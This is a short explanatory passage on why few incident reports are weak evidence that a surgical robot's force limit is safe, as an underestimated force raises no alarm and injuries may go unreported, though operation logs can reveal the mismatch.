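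A small number of incident reports is weak evidence that a force limit is safe. If the force estimate is too low and the forceps damage the bowel, the surgeon sees a normal reading and gets no alarm. The injury may appear only days later, when the hospital may treat it as an ordinary complication and never report the robot. If the robot's log of the operation still exists, the manufacturer can check whether the joint signals showed a high force while the network's estimate stayed low.
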